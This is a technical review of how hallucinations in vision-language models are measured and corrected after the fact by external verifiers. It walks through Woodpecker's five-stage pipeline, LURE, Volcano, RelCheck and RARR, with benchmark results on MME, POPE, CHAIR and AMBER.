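# Correcting AI output with external verifiers, and the case for targeting the errors that put people at risk

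## What a hallucination is and where it can be corrected

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a statement by a model that contradicts its input or the facts, or has no support in them. The term covers both a citation that a chatbot makes up and a bench that a model describes in a photograph without one. The second kind of error occurs in vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Many papers call them multimodal large language models, or MLLMs.

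Researchers differ on which outputs count as hallucinations. For image captions, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes objects that the image contradicts from objects that it cannot confirm, but counts both as hallucinations. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that for text models the term should cover only confident wrong answers, because these give the reader no reason to check, whereas "I don't know" is a warning. Of the papers they examined with "hallucination" in the title, 35% defined the word as a confident or plausible error.

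*Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), illustrates the usual types of visual error with a model's description of a single image. The description mentions benches, a fence and clouds, which are object errors because the image contains none of them. It also mentions "pink blossoms", which is an attribute error because the blossoms are there but the colour is wrong. Its claim that people are standing around a woman and watching her is a relation error, because the people and the woman are in the image but do not stand in that relation to each other. Bai and colleagues classify wrong counts as attribute errors, though some researchers treat them as a separate type.

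A description can also fail by leaving things out. Bai and colleagues treat omissions as secondary, arguing that people mind them less than false statements, but the evidence is a little more mixed. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) cites a video-description contest whose judges cared more about correctness than detail, but also a study in which visually impaired users disagreed about whether they wanted fuller captions or more correct ones.

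### How a model writes a description

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A claim is a unit of meaning, a single statement that is true or false by itself. "Two dogs lie on a red sofa" makes five claims (there are dogs, there are two of them, there is a sofa, it is red, the dogs are lying on it), and the model may get four right and one wrong.

In the common design that Bai and colleagues describe, a vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, and a connecting module converts those features into input for the language model. At each step *t*, the language model computes the probability of every token in its vocabulary given the image, the prompt and the text so far, written p(token *t* | image, prompt, tokens 1 to *t* − 1). The system picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer ends.

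No step in this loop compares a claim with the image. The image influences the next token, but so do the preceding words, which can favor a different one. Rohrbach and colleagues give an example from an early captioning system, which wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture without a fork. The error came from common word patterns. A model that had only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while one that had only the preceding words predicted "fork", "spoon" or "bowl".

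Larger models have the same weakness. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) tested four of them on MSCOCO, a public collection of labelled photographs from which developers had built much of the models' training data. On average, about half of the objects the models invented were among the ten most common in the collection. Long answers add to the problem because, as Bai and colleagues report, the model gives more weight to what it has already written and less to the image as the text grows. A false word also becomes part of the input for every later token.

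### Four points of intervention

Developers can intervene in training, which changes the model itself. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) uses preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers until it favours the better answer in each pair. This requires the model's weights (the numbers it has learned), suitable data and computing power. The model's owner has all of these, but outsiders can do it only if the owner has released the weights.

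A second option is to leave the weights unchanged and alter the model's internal numerical states while it runs. *Attention Reallocation* (2025) does this by redistributing attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input counts at each step. Activation steering also alters internal states to change the model's behaviour. These methods require access to read and overwrite values inside the running model, which companies that sell access over the internet do not normally allow.

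Other methods act on the choice of the next token. The model computes its probabilities as usual, and the method adjusts them before the system picks a token, as in *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025). These methods generally need access to the probabilities at every step and control over how the system picks. An exception is changing the randomness of the choice, which Kim and colleagues point out requires no access to a model's internals, like rephrasing the question. These methods can also overlap with checking. *Generate, but Verify* (2025) describes a method that checks the text during generation and goes back to resample it.

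Hallucinations can be corrected at a final stage, after the model has finished its answer. In this post-hoc correction, a verifier checks whether the input or the facts support each claim, and a corrector, usually a language model, uses the verifier's findings to rewrite the answer. The verifier is external if it is separate from the model that wrote the claim. Woodpecker, a 2023 system for image descriptions, is the standard example. Post-hoc correction needs only the question, the image and the answer, so a customer can apply it to a model whose internal workings are secret.

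In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) use "mitigation" only for improving or trimming an existing output, and call changes to data and training "prevention". Most other researchers call both "mitigation".

### How researchers count the errors

Many of the scores are based on precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are right, and recall, the share of real cases that it finds. Suppose a model answers "yes, there is a dog" for ten pictures, and eight of them show a dog. Its precision is 80%. If the whole set has sixteen dog pictures, its recall is 50%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either is low.

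POPE, a test introduced by Li and colleagues, asks yes/no questions about whether an object is in an image, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the objects are present. They chose the absent ones in three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from objects that often appear alongside what the image does show. The last setting, which they call adversarial, is the hardest. For example, it might ask about a mouse when the image shows only a desk and laptop. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models they tested, fell from 88.7% accuracy with random objects to 74.4% with adversarial ones. The original test had 500 images and six questions per image in each setting. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* uses a version with 27,000 questions across three image collections.

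A POPE F1 score is easy to misread without the precision and recall behind it. MultiModal-GPT, a 2023 model, answered "yes" to every adversarial question. It therefore identified every object that was present (100% recall) and was right half the time (50% precision), which gave it an F1 of 66.7 even though it did not distinguish present objects from absent ones.

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes that strategy less rewarding by asking two questions about every image, one with the true answer "yes" and one with the true answer "no". The score on a subtask is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly, so the maximum is 200 and random guessing yields about 75. Hallucination researchers mostly use four of the 14 subtasks: existence, count, position and colour. Each has only 30 images, so a single wrong answer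 on an otherwise perfect image lowers the score by five points. On counting, OpenAI's GPT-4V got 86.67% of the questions and 73.33% of the pairs right, for a score of 160, and it lost the other 40 points through just eight wrong answers. Small differences between methods on MME are therefore somewhat unreliable.

Yes/no questions test these models indirectly, since people usually want free text from them. CHAIR, from Rohrbach and colleagues, evaluates the text itself by measuring the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image. For a picture with no bench, the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" scores 0.33 because one of the three objects it mentions is absent. A second version measures the share of sentences, or in later work whole captions, that mention at least one absent object, which is 1.00 in this example. Lower scores are better in both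 versions.

CHAIR scores change with the prompt and the length of the description, which is a known defect. When Li and colleagues asked the model LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", the descriptions grew by about 40% and the share of false objects rose from 10.5% to 18.8%, although the model was the same. A method can also lower a model's CHAIR score by making its descriptions less detailed, and a description that mentions only "a woman" may well have no errors but be of little use.

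Coverage is the share of the objects in an image that the answer mentions, so an answer that mentions three of six objects has 50% coverage. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) calls the same quantity recall and reports it alongside CHAIR, so that readers can see whether a drop in false objects came with a loss of real content.

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests models with both free descriptions and yes/no questions. Annotators labeled 1,004 images for the objects present, their attributes, which objects touch, and which absent objects a model would be likely to hallucinate. For a dog lying on a carpet, a model first describes the image and then answers questions such as whether the dog is running. The benchmark scores the descriptions on CHAIR, coverage and the share of responses with any false object. GPT-4V had a lower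 CHAIR score than Qwen-VL (4.6% against 5.5%) and much higher coverage (67.1% against 49.4%), but more of its responses contained a false object (30.7% against 23.6%), presumably because it mentioned many more objects.

AMBER's precision and recall cover only questions whose true answer is "no", because those are the ones that lead a model to hallucinate. In POPE, "yes" is the positive answer. The model mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" to almost every question, so its recall was above 99% on POPE but 9.4% on AMBER's questions about absent objects.

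### Visual errors in current models

The models in those 2023 papers are obsolete. The best current models rarely fail an easy question on a single try, but they still fail some, mostly on images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols.

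The 73% is a share of the remaining errors and does not give a rate for everyday use. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) selected even more strongly in *HumanSightBench*, keeping 2,876 visual questions that three people had each solved and removing those that models already handled well. On the remaining questions, GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, solved 65.6% within three tries, and no model scored above 27.5% on counting.

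However, current models are not worse than people at every visual task. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra beat the pooled human participants in every category of spatial question about real scenes. It scored 94.2% against 87.2% on relations, such as which object is closer, and 85.6% against 71.3% on questions that depend on a distance threshold. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough, and on simulated scenes people did better than every base model. Still, it suggests that some of the errors left in a model's answer are much harder for a reader to catch than others. Many people would spot a miscounted row of mugs at a glance if they had the picture, but many of the same people would miss a wrong distance.

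Researchers disagree about how such differences should affect correction. Some, as in Woodpecker, check every claim that a verifier can check and rewrite whatever fails. Others prioritize errors by the danger they pose to people, and above all distinguish obvious hallucinations, which most people detect, from elusive ones, which most people miss or detect only slowly.

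## The case for checking and correcting every claim: Woodpecker

In 2023 the usual way to reduce hallucinations in a vision-language model was to train it further on specially prepared examples. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Woodpecker*, objected that this required too much data and computing power and had side effects. One such method, LRV-Instruction, kept its training answers short because models hallucinate more in long text. The retrained model usually made fewer false statements, but its descriptions lost detail. Another, VIGC, built each answer over several rounds, which reduced errors but slowed the model down.

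Yin and colleagues argue that correcting the finished text avoids these drawbacks. Woodpecker leaves the model unchanged, so it needs no training data. Like other post-hoc methods, it can work with any vision-language model, including one whose weights are secret. The four models in their experiments all had public weights, but the method does not require them. A person can read the output of every step, and the corrected answer comes with evidence for what it says about the image.

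Other researchers had already corrected the output of text models by checking its claims against retrieved documents. That approach is hard to apply to images because usually no document describes a user's own photograph. Woodpecker therefore extracts the facts from the image itself, using models that specialize in narrower visual tasks. Yin and colleagues believed they were the first to correct visual hallucinations after the model had finished its answer.

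They do not rank errors by importance, so a wrong colour and an invented person go through the same steps.

### One sentence through the five stages

In an appendix to the paper, a model captioned a photograph of an elephant that "is walking on a dirt ground with a blue bag and a tire nearby", but the photograph shows two tires. The appendix gives only the text before and after correction, so the intermediate outputs below are what the paper's prompts and templates would probably produce.

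The pipeline starts with key concept extraction. GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model from OpenAI, receives the sentence without the image, along with instructions and a few worked examples. It must list the concrete objects in the singular, merge those that are essentially the same, and skip anything abstract or tentative. For this sentence, it would return "elephant", "bag" and "tire".

In the question formulation stage, Woodpecker uses a fixed template to ask whether the image contains each object and, if so, how many. GPT-3.5-turbo then writes questions about attributes, such as "What is the elephant doing?", "What color is the bag?" and "Where is the tire?" It labels each question with the object's name so that later stages can match the answer to the right object. Yin and colleagues also instruct it not to assume that the description is true. A question such as "What color is the second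 dog?" presupposes a second dog and can lead the next model to accept the mistake.

Other instructions at this stage narrow what the pipeline checks. GPT-3.5-turbo must ask simple questions that are easy to decide by looking, preferably about one object each. It must avoid questions that need complex reasoning and skip any part of the description with words like "maybe" or "likely". It does not have to ask about every object on the list, although the template still covers existence and number. In practice, "every claim" means every claim that the available tools can readily check. Woodpecker selects claims by how easy they are to check and takes no account of the harm an error could do. Many readers could probably settle these easy visual claims themselves if they had the picture.

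Visual knowledge validation is the first stage that uses the image, and it has two verifiers. One is Grounding DINO, an open-set object detector, which searches for whatever object a user names instead of choosing from a fixed list of categories. It draws a box around each match, and the number of boxes serves as the count. It keeps only the matches that meet its confidence thresholds, which Yin and colleagues left at their default values. In the elephant photograph, it found one elephant, one bag and two tires.

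The other verifier, BLIP-2, answers the attribute questions from the image with short replies such as "walking" and "blue". Yin and colleagues preferred it to a larger conversational model because its answers are shorter and contain fewer hallucinations. But like the model it checks, BLIP-2 takes in images and produces text, so it can make the same kinds of mistake.

Visual claim generation turns these results into statements. Woodpecker puts the detector's findings into templates ("There are {counts} {name}" or "There is no {name}"), and another language model merges each attribute question with its answer, so that "What color is the bag?" and "blue" become "The bag is blue." Yin and colleagues call the list of statements a visual knowledge base. It contains object counts with their bounding boxes, and facts about single objects, several objects, or objects and the background.

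In the last stage, correction, GPT-3.5-turbo receives the knowledge base and the original description, again without the image. Its instructions are to change as little as possible, keep correct sentences, make the numbers match the counts, and put each object's box after its name. In the example, it changed "a tire" to "two tires". It also added "In this snapshot" at the start and split the sentence in two, neither of which corrected anything. These extra edits are harmless here, but they do not strictly follow the instruction to change as little as possible.

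### The boxes and the record of each step

In the corrected text, the word "elephant" is followed by [0.306, 0.4, 0.636, 0.783]. These are the coordinates of a bounding box, a rectangle that marks where the detector found the object. The first two numbers locate the box's top left corner and the last two its bottom right corner, as fractions of the image's width and height. The elephant spans about 31% to 64% of the way across the image and 40% to 78% of the way down. "Two tires" comes with two boxes, one of them in the bottom left corner of the image, so a reader who doubts the count knows where to look. Yin and colleagues present the boxes as a convenient way to check the answer, but they did not test whether they help readers.

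A box also doesn't prove that the object is there. It marks where Grounding DINO found a match for the word "tire", so if the detector mistakes a barrel for a tire, the barrel gets a box. The box does make the mistake easier to spot for someone who checks the image. A claim that an object is absent has no box to check.

The intermediate outputs are useful mainly to developers. If the corrected description had the wrong number of tires, a developer could check the knowledge base to see whether the detector had miscounted or the corrector had ignored a correct count. Retraining a model doesn't leave a comparable record for individual answers. *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023), which several of the same researchers wrote, also describes the method as interpretable because people can check the result of each step.

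Because the stages are separate, their parts can also be replaced. Bai and colleagues note that each component can be either a set of handwritten rules or an existing model. Someone building the pipeline today could keep the five stages but use a newer detector, question-answering model and corrector. The scores below therefore apply to the 2023 components and may not hold for the design in general.

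### Results on MME

Yin and colleagues tested Woodpecker on LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, mPLUG-Owl and Otter, four models from 2023 that have since been superseded. Accuracy rose for all four on POPE, but MME better shows which errors the pipeline can correct because it tests more than whether objects exist.

Yes/no tests do not suit a system that edits descriptions, and some models also replied with emojis or web addresses. Yin and colleagues searched each reply for "yes" or "no" and combined that answer with the question to form a full claim. If a model answered "Yes" when asked about a dog, the pipeline received "Yes, there is a dog in the image." They also gave the corrector the original question.

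The table shows the scores before and after correction, out of 200 for each subtask and 800 in total.

| Model | Existence | Count | Position | Colour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 195.00 → 195.00 | 95.00 → 160.00 | 53.33 → 55.00 | 78.33 → 155.00 | 421.67 → 565.00 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 100.00 → 183.33 | 61.67 → 163.33 | 53.33 → 60.00 | 65.00 → 121.67 | 280.00 → 528.33 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 101.67 → 200.00 | 73.33 → 131.67 | 58.33 → 78.33 | 66.67 → 145.00 | 300.00 → 555.00 |
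| Otter | 185.00 → 195.00 | 95.00 → 160.00 | 50.00 → 51.67 | 118.33 → 165.00 | 448.33 → 571.67 |

Almost all of LLaVA's improvement came from counting and colour. It had little room to improve on existence, where it already scored 195 out of 200, whereas mPLUG-Owl rose from 101.67 to 200. Gains ranged from 58 to 102 points in counting and from 47 to 78 in colour. Although the subtasks are small, these gains are far too large to come from one or two answers.

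Correction also brought the four totals much closer together, narrowing the gap between the best and worst models from 168 points to 43. LLaVA and Otter both ended with 160 on counting. This suggests that the corrected answers depended much more on the verifiers than on the models that wrote the originals. That helps anyone who has to use a weak model, but it also means that the verifiers' abilities roughly limit what correction can achieve.

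The scores after correction are more informative than the gains, because the gains depend on starting scores that vary a lot between papers. Yin and colleagues report a total of 280 for MiniGPT-4 before correction. For a model of the same name, the four subtask scores in *Fine-tuning Multimodal LLMs to Follow Zero-shot Demonstrative Instructions* (2023) add up to 430, and those reported by Fu and colleagues add up to about 242. For LLaVA, the Woodpecker paper reports the higher score, 421.67 compared with 205 in *Fine-tuning Multimodal LLMs*. Different model versions may explain part of this, and so may different scoring rules. Fu and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it did not begin with "yes" or "no", while Yin and colleagues extracted the keyword. If MiniGPT-4 had started from 430 and ended at the same score, its gain would have been about 98 points instead of 248.

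### Why position hardly improved

Position was the exception. LLaVA and Otter each gained 1.67 points, equivalent to one more right answer out of 60. After correction, three of the four models still scored below the 75 points expected from random guessing. A model that answers "yes" to everything gets 50, because it is right on half the questions but never on both questions about an image. Scores of 52 to 60 are close to that, so the pipeline probably left many wrong "yes" answers uncorrected.

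Yin and colleagues suggest two possible causes: BLIP-2 may be weak at judging positions, and GPT-3.5-turbo may not have interpreted the bounding boxes well enough to work out positions from them.

Independent evidence supports the first explanation. When Fu and colleagues tested BLIP-2 by itself, it answered 56.67% of position questions and 16.67% of the pairs correctly, for a score of about 73, which is no better than guessing. On colour, where Woodpecker worked well, BLIP-2 scored about 148.

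But BLIP-2's weakness does not easily explain the whole result. If the corrector had adopted BLIP-2's answers, the corrected models should have scored around 73 on position, but three of them scored 60 or less. This comparison is approximate, because the two papers may have used different versions of BLIP-2 and certainly asked it different questions. Some of the loss probably occurred elsewhere in the pipeline, perhaps partly because the instructions for writing questions favour questions about a single object. "Where is the tire?" may get the answer "on the ground", which does not settle whether the tire is to the left of the elephant.

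The detector's boxes often contain the missing information. In the elephant photograph, one tire's box ends 21% of the way across the image and the elephant's begins at 31%, so that tire is to the left of the elephant. A short program could make this comparison reliably, but Woodpecker left it to a language model that had only a list of coordinates. The program could not determine which of two objects is closer to the camera, because a flat box does not record distance.

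### A test with a model that always answers "yes"

To find out what each verifier contributed, Yin and colleagues replaced the vision-language model with a dummy that answered "Yes" to every MME question. The dummy had no information about the image, so any improvement had to come from the pipeline. They ran the pipeline with only the detector's findings in the knowledge base, with only BLIP-2's, and with both.

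The detector, Grounding DINO, produced most of the gains in existence and counting, and BLIP-2 produced most of those in colour. The full pipeline gave the best results overall, which confirms that both are necessary. These results are expected, since the detector supplies the counts and BLIP-2 the attributes. This division also makes errors easier to trace, because a wrong number in a corrected description most likely comes from the detector, and a wrong colour from BLIP-2.

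With the same dummy, Yin and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of all questions for which the pipeline kept a right answer or corrected a wrong one. Accuracy was 79.2%. The other 20.8% were either omissions, where the pipeline failed to correct a wrong answer, or miscorrections, where it made a right answer wrong. They describe the rates of both errors as relatively low.

The correct answer to half of MME's questions is "yes", so the dummy was already right 50% of the time. The pipeline raised accuracy to 79.2%, a substantial improvement of about 29 percentage points, but about one answer in five was still wrong.

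A dummy is also an unusual model to correct because its only errors are claims that something is so when it isn't. Real models also deny things that are true, and they write longer answers in which one correction can affect the sentences around it. The 79.2% therefore measures how well the verifiers and the corrector handle simple claims, and it does not directly predict how often Woodpecker would be right about a full description.

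### GPT-4V's ratings of full descriptions

To judge free text, Yin and colleagues used GPT-4V, which had just become available to the public. Earlier researchers had used a text-only version of GPT-4 and given it captions and object locations in place of the image, which loses much of what the picture contains. GPT-4V could compare both descriptions with the image directly. At the time, however, people could give it images only by hand through a website with strict limits, so the test used only ten description requests from LLaVA-QA90, a set of questions about photographs.

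GPT-4V rated each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy and for what the paper calls detailedness. The averages before and after correction were as follows:

| Model | Accuracy | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7.1 → 7.8 | 7.1 → 8.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 7.0 → 8.2 | 6.4 → 8.8 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 5.4 → 5.7 | 6.4 → 6.4 |
| Otter | 7.0 → 8.5 | 6.7 → 8.8 |

Woodpecker barely helped mPLUG-Owl, although Yin and colleagues call the gains consistent. The model's accuracy rating rose by an average of 0.3 over ten descriptions, even though it started lowest and had the most room to improve. Its detail rating did not change. The paper does not explain this result. On MME, which uses yes/no questions, mPLUG-Owl gained 255 points, the most of the four models, so success on such questions may not carry over to descriptions.

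The ratings for detail are hard to interpret because the boxes raise them, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. In the elephant example, GPT-4V raised its rating for detail from 6 to 9 and gave the boxes as the reason, although the only new fact about the scene was the second tire. Knowing how much of the average gain comes from the boxes would require rating the corrected text without them.

The ratings for accuracy are somewhat better evidence. GPT-4V gave the original elephant description an 8 and the corrected version a 10 because it had the right number of tires, which is what a judge should reward. But the boxes made it obvious which text had been corrected, and the prompt always put the original first. Yin and colleagues asked GPT-4V not to let the order affect its judgment, but they did not swap the two texts to check whether it did. GPT-4V also scored only 95 on position in Fu and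 colleagues' results, so it may well have missed the kind of errors that Woodpecker was worst at correcting.

### Newer models without correction

Correction brought small public models close to the best commercial systems of the time, at least on the four MME subtasks. Otter's total score after correction was 571.67, while Fu and colleagues' scores for GPT-4V add up to 595.

Better training soon achieved as much without a verifier. An updated edition of Fu and colleagues' results includes an uncorrected LLaVA, evidently a later version, that scored about 643 points in total. The older LLaVA scored 565 after correction. Both scored 510 on existence, counting and colour combined, so the whole difference comes from position, where the newer model scored 133 and the older one 55.

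Researchers still use MME and models from that period. *Beyond Logits* (2026), for example, reports MME results for LLaVA-1.5, a model from late 2023. But the original Woodpecker experiments cannot show how much the pipeline would help a current model. Woodpecker helped most where the verifier was much better than the model at a particular task, as with mPLUG-Owl on existence, and did not help where LLaVA was already as good as the detector. As models improve, such a pipeline needs verifiers that also improve or that have information the model lacks.

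## Later verify-and-correct pipelines for images and text

Woodpecker relies on external verifiers, but two other systems from late 2023 do not. LURE trains a second model to revise descriptions, and Volcano trains a single model to write an answer and then criticize it.

### LURE: a trained reviser

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023) built LURE around three patterns they found in false objects, described in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. These objects often appear alongside the real ones in training data, they tend to come late in a description, and the model's uncertainty was usually high when it generated them. They measured uncertainty as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the word, so a probability of 0.9 scores about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 scores about 2.3.

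LURE trains a vision-language model, usually MiniGPT-4, to recover a correct description from an image and a damaged version of the text. The training data started as correct descriptions of 5,000 images. GPT-3.5 added plausible objects that were absent from the images, and a placeholder meaning "I don't know" replaced objects that were uncertain or appeared late in the description. When LURE corrects a new description, it puts placeholders in the same kinds of places, and the trained model either fills each one or removes it. Unlike Woodpecker, LURE leaves no list of findings for a person to inspect.

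LURE cut the share of MiniGPT-4's image descriptions that mentioned at least one object not in the image from 26.8% to 19.7%, and mPLUG-Owl's from 71.2% to 18.8%. Training MiniGPT-4 itself on the same data raised its share to 31.0%, so the extra data alone does not explain the gain. These CHAIR scores do not measure how many real objects the reviser removed along with the false ones. LURE also needs the original model's word probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

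### Volcano: a model that checks itself

In *Volcano*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2023) trained LLaVA-1.5 to do every step. The model answers a question about an image, writes feedback on its answer, and revises the answer using the feedback. It then compares the old and new answers, shown in random order, and picks one. If it picks the new answer, it repeats the process, for up to three rounds in total.

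When a model checks its own output, whatever caused a mistake may also keep the model from catching it. If its vision encoder cannot tell a fork from a spoon, or if the model has learned a strong association between forks and plates of food, a second look may well produce the same answer. Patil, Saxena and Andreopoulos (2026) make this objection to self-feedback in *RelCheck*. Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025) add in *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* that simply telling a model to double-check often fails because it justifies its first answer.

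Lee and colleagues argue that feedback makes the model use the image more. They found that the model attended more to image features while writing feedback than while writing the first answer. But they included only cases in which the revision had improved the answer, so the measurement does not show how often feedback helps.

Their own ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, is more informative. It used MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open questions about images on which GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 5 and a score below 3 counts as a hallucination. The results for the smaller version of the model were:

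| System | Average score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, without Volcano's training | 2.42 | 55% |
| Volcano, first answer only | 2.45 | 52% |
| Volcano, revision always accepted | 2.33 | 56% |
| Volcano, with the choice between versions | 2.60 | 49% |

Always accepting Volcano's revision was worse than not revising. The model was better at choosing between two answers than at improving one, and even when it could choose, revision lowered the hallucination rate by only three points, or about three questions. On counting questions, Volcano scored below the untrained LLaVA-1.5 (1.75 against 2.50). That category is small, but the larger version of Volcano also did worse there. Woodpecker's separate object detector helped it a lot on counting.

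Volcano outscored Woodpecker (1.98) and LURE (1.90) on the same test, and Lee and colleagues attribute this to its feedback. But LLaVA-1.5 also outscored both without any revision, so much of the difference may come from the model Volcano started with. Volcano took 5.8 seconds per answer, compared with 2.7 for LLaVA-1.5.

Self-checking is more likely to work when the second look adds information. In Sanogo and Ardiccioni's method, the same model re-examines enlarged crops of image regions that received little attention the first time. The crops reveal details that were too small in the full image. In their example, a count of cars in a parking lot rises from 12 to 21. The method lowered the hallucination rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small public model, by 9.8 percentage points. It requires access to the model's attention weights and word probabilities.

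### RelCheck: evidence about relations

RelCheck, from September 2026, returns to external verification and targets position, the subtask where Woodpecker brought little improvement. It keeps Woodpecker's steps for producing claims about objects and attributes but makes one important change, replacing BLIP-2 with GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, to answer the attribute questions. Patil and colleagues then add two layers of evidence about how objects relate to each other.

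One layer is a scene graph, a list of triples that each contain a subject, a relation and an object. A model called RelTR predicts the triples from the image alone. Suppose a cat is wearing a white hat, but the caption describes the cat as "holding" it. The object detector finds a cat and a hat, and a question about colour confirms that the hat is white, so neither check catches the error. RelTR supplies the triple (cat, wearing, hat), so the corrector can change the verb.

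The other layer comes from a short program that compares the detector's boxes. If x is the horizontal centre of a box, as a fraction of the image's width, the program applies this rule:

object A is left of object B if x(A) < x(B) − 0.08

The margin of 0.08 prevents claims about objects that are almost aligned. A similar rule on vertical centres covers "above". A box that lies inside another, with a 5% tolerance, counts as "on" or "inside". Woodpecker left this calculation to a language model. In the elephant photograph, the elephant's centre is at about 0.47, so the program would place any object whose centre is at less than 0.39 to its left, including one of the tires.

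The layers can contradict each other, so the corrector's instructions rank them by reliability:

1. Object counts from the detector, which are highly reliable when there are few objects.
2. Answers about attributes, provided that the detector found the right object.
3. Scene-graph triples. The corrector may trust a triple that is there, but a missing one proves nothing because RelTR may have overlooked the relation.
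4. Box geometry, which is reliable for left, right, above and below if the objects are well separated. The corrector must ignore it for "in front of" and "behind", which depend on depth.

If a triple contradicts the description but an object or attribute claim supports it, RelCheck keeps the description. It ranks verifiers only by how far to trust each one. Like Woodpecker, it does not account for how much harm an error could do.

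The corrector, GPT-5.4, returns the new text with a list of its edits and the evidence for each. As a final check, RelCheck measures the edit distance between the old and new texts, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. If the distance is below 3 or above 50, RelCheck discards the correction and returns the original. Changing "left" to "right" takes four edits, so it passes.

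The upper limit blocks wholesale rewrites, which could introduce new errors, and the lower limit blocks changes that Patil and colleagues consider trivial. But the number of edits is a crude measure of a correction's importance. Changing "3 dogs" to "4 dogs" takes one edit, so the gate would reject it. A long description with several errors could need more than 50 edits, and then all of the errors would remain.

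### What RelCheck gained

Patil and colleagues tested RelCheck only on LLaVA v1 13B, an old model from 2023. They compared it with the uncorrected model and with their own reimplementation of Woodpecker, which used the same detector and the same GPT-5.4-mini answers. The MME scores, out of 200 per subtask, were:

| Subtask | Uncorrected | Woodpecker-style | RelCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 130.0 | 185.0 | 195.0 |
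| Count | 58.3 | 146.7 | 146.7 |
| Position | 50.0 | 103.3 | 135.0 |
| Colour | 55.0 | 150.0 | 153.3 |
| Total | 293.3 | 585.0 | 630.0 |

The uncorrected model answered both position questions correctly for none of the 30 images, compared with 11 for the Woodpecker-style system and 18 for RelCheck. Counting scores did not change, as expected, because neither new layer counts anything. On POPE, RelCheck led by about one percentage point.

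RelCheck also uses a stronger corrector, GPT-5.4, than the Woodpecker-style system, which uses GPT-5.4-mini, so Patil and colleagues tested that change by itself. With GPT-5.4 but no new evidence, the total was 580, slightly below the Woodpecker-style system's 585. Adding box geometry raised it to 618.3, and adding the scene graph brought it to 630. The stronger corrector evidently could not make up for missing facts about the image. The geometry program produced evidence for 52 of the 60 position questions and for very few of the others, which fits the pattern of gains.

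The size of the improvement is less certain. RelCheck and the Woodpecker-style system gave different answers to 35 of the 240 questions, and RelCheck was right on 21 of them and wrong on 14. Its 45-point lead therefore comes from a net gain of seven answers. Patil and colleagues report a statistically significant gain (p = 0.025) for the full system over a version with the stronger corrector but no new evidence. The same kind of test gives a p-value of roughly 0.3 for the 21 to 14 split, so chance could easily explain the lead over the Woodpecker-style system. The position questions also suit the geometry program unusually well, since, according to Patil and colleagues, they test only left and right.

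Much of the rise from 293.3 to 585 probably comes from the newer components. The Woodpecker-style system scored 103.3 on position, whereas no model in the original Woodpecker experiments scored above 78.33 after correction. GPT-5.4-mini is a far more capable vision-language model than LLaVA v1. Someone who can send it the image could ask it the original question directly, but Patil and colleagues did not include that option in their comparison. In Fu and colleagues' updated results, the later LLaVA did slightly better without correction than LLaVA v1 did with RelCheck.

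### RARR and the correction of text

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022), a text version of this approach, predates Woodpecker. It uses web search for evidence and PaLM, a Google language model, for most of the other steps. RARR generates questions that cover the passage's claims, searches the web for each question, and keeps the most relevant snippet of up to four sentences. PaLM then checks whether the snippet and the passage imply the same answer to the question. If they disagree, PaLM identifies the words at fault and rewrites the passage with as few changes as possible.

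One worked example in RARR's prompts says that during sleep the nose switches between nostrils "about every 45 minutes". The question "How often do your nostrils switch?" leads to an article that gives an average of about two hours, and the correction changes only the number. The snippet from the article does not mention sleep, so even this example correction goes slightly beyond its evidence.

Gao and colleagues measured both how well the evidence supported the edited passage and how well the edit preserved the original, because an editor could get perfect support by replacing the passage with a copy of the source. On factual answers written by PaLM, RARR raised the share of sentences that its evidence fully supported from 35.4% to 43.4%, and human judges found that it kept the original intent in 90% of passages. EFEC, an earlier editor working from the same evidence, reached 48.3% support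 but kept the intent in only 16%, often because it cut the passage to a single sentence.

RARR also rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the text. RelCheck's upper limit is the same number, but RARR makes its edits one at a time, so a passage with several errors can still change substantially.

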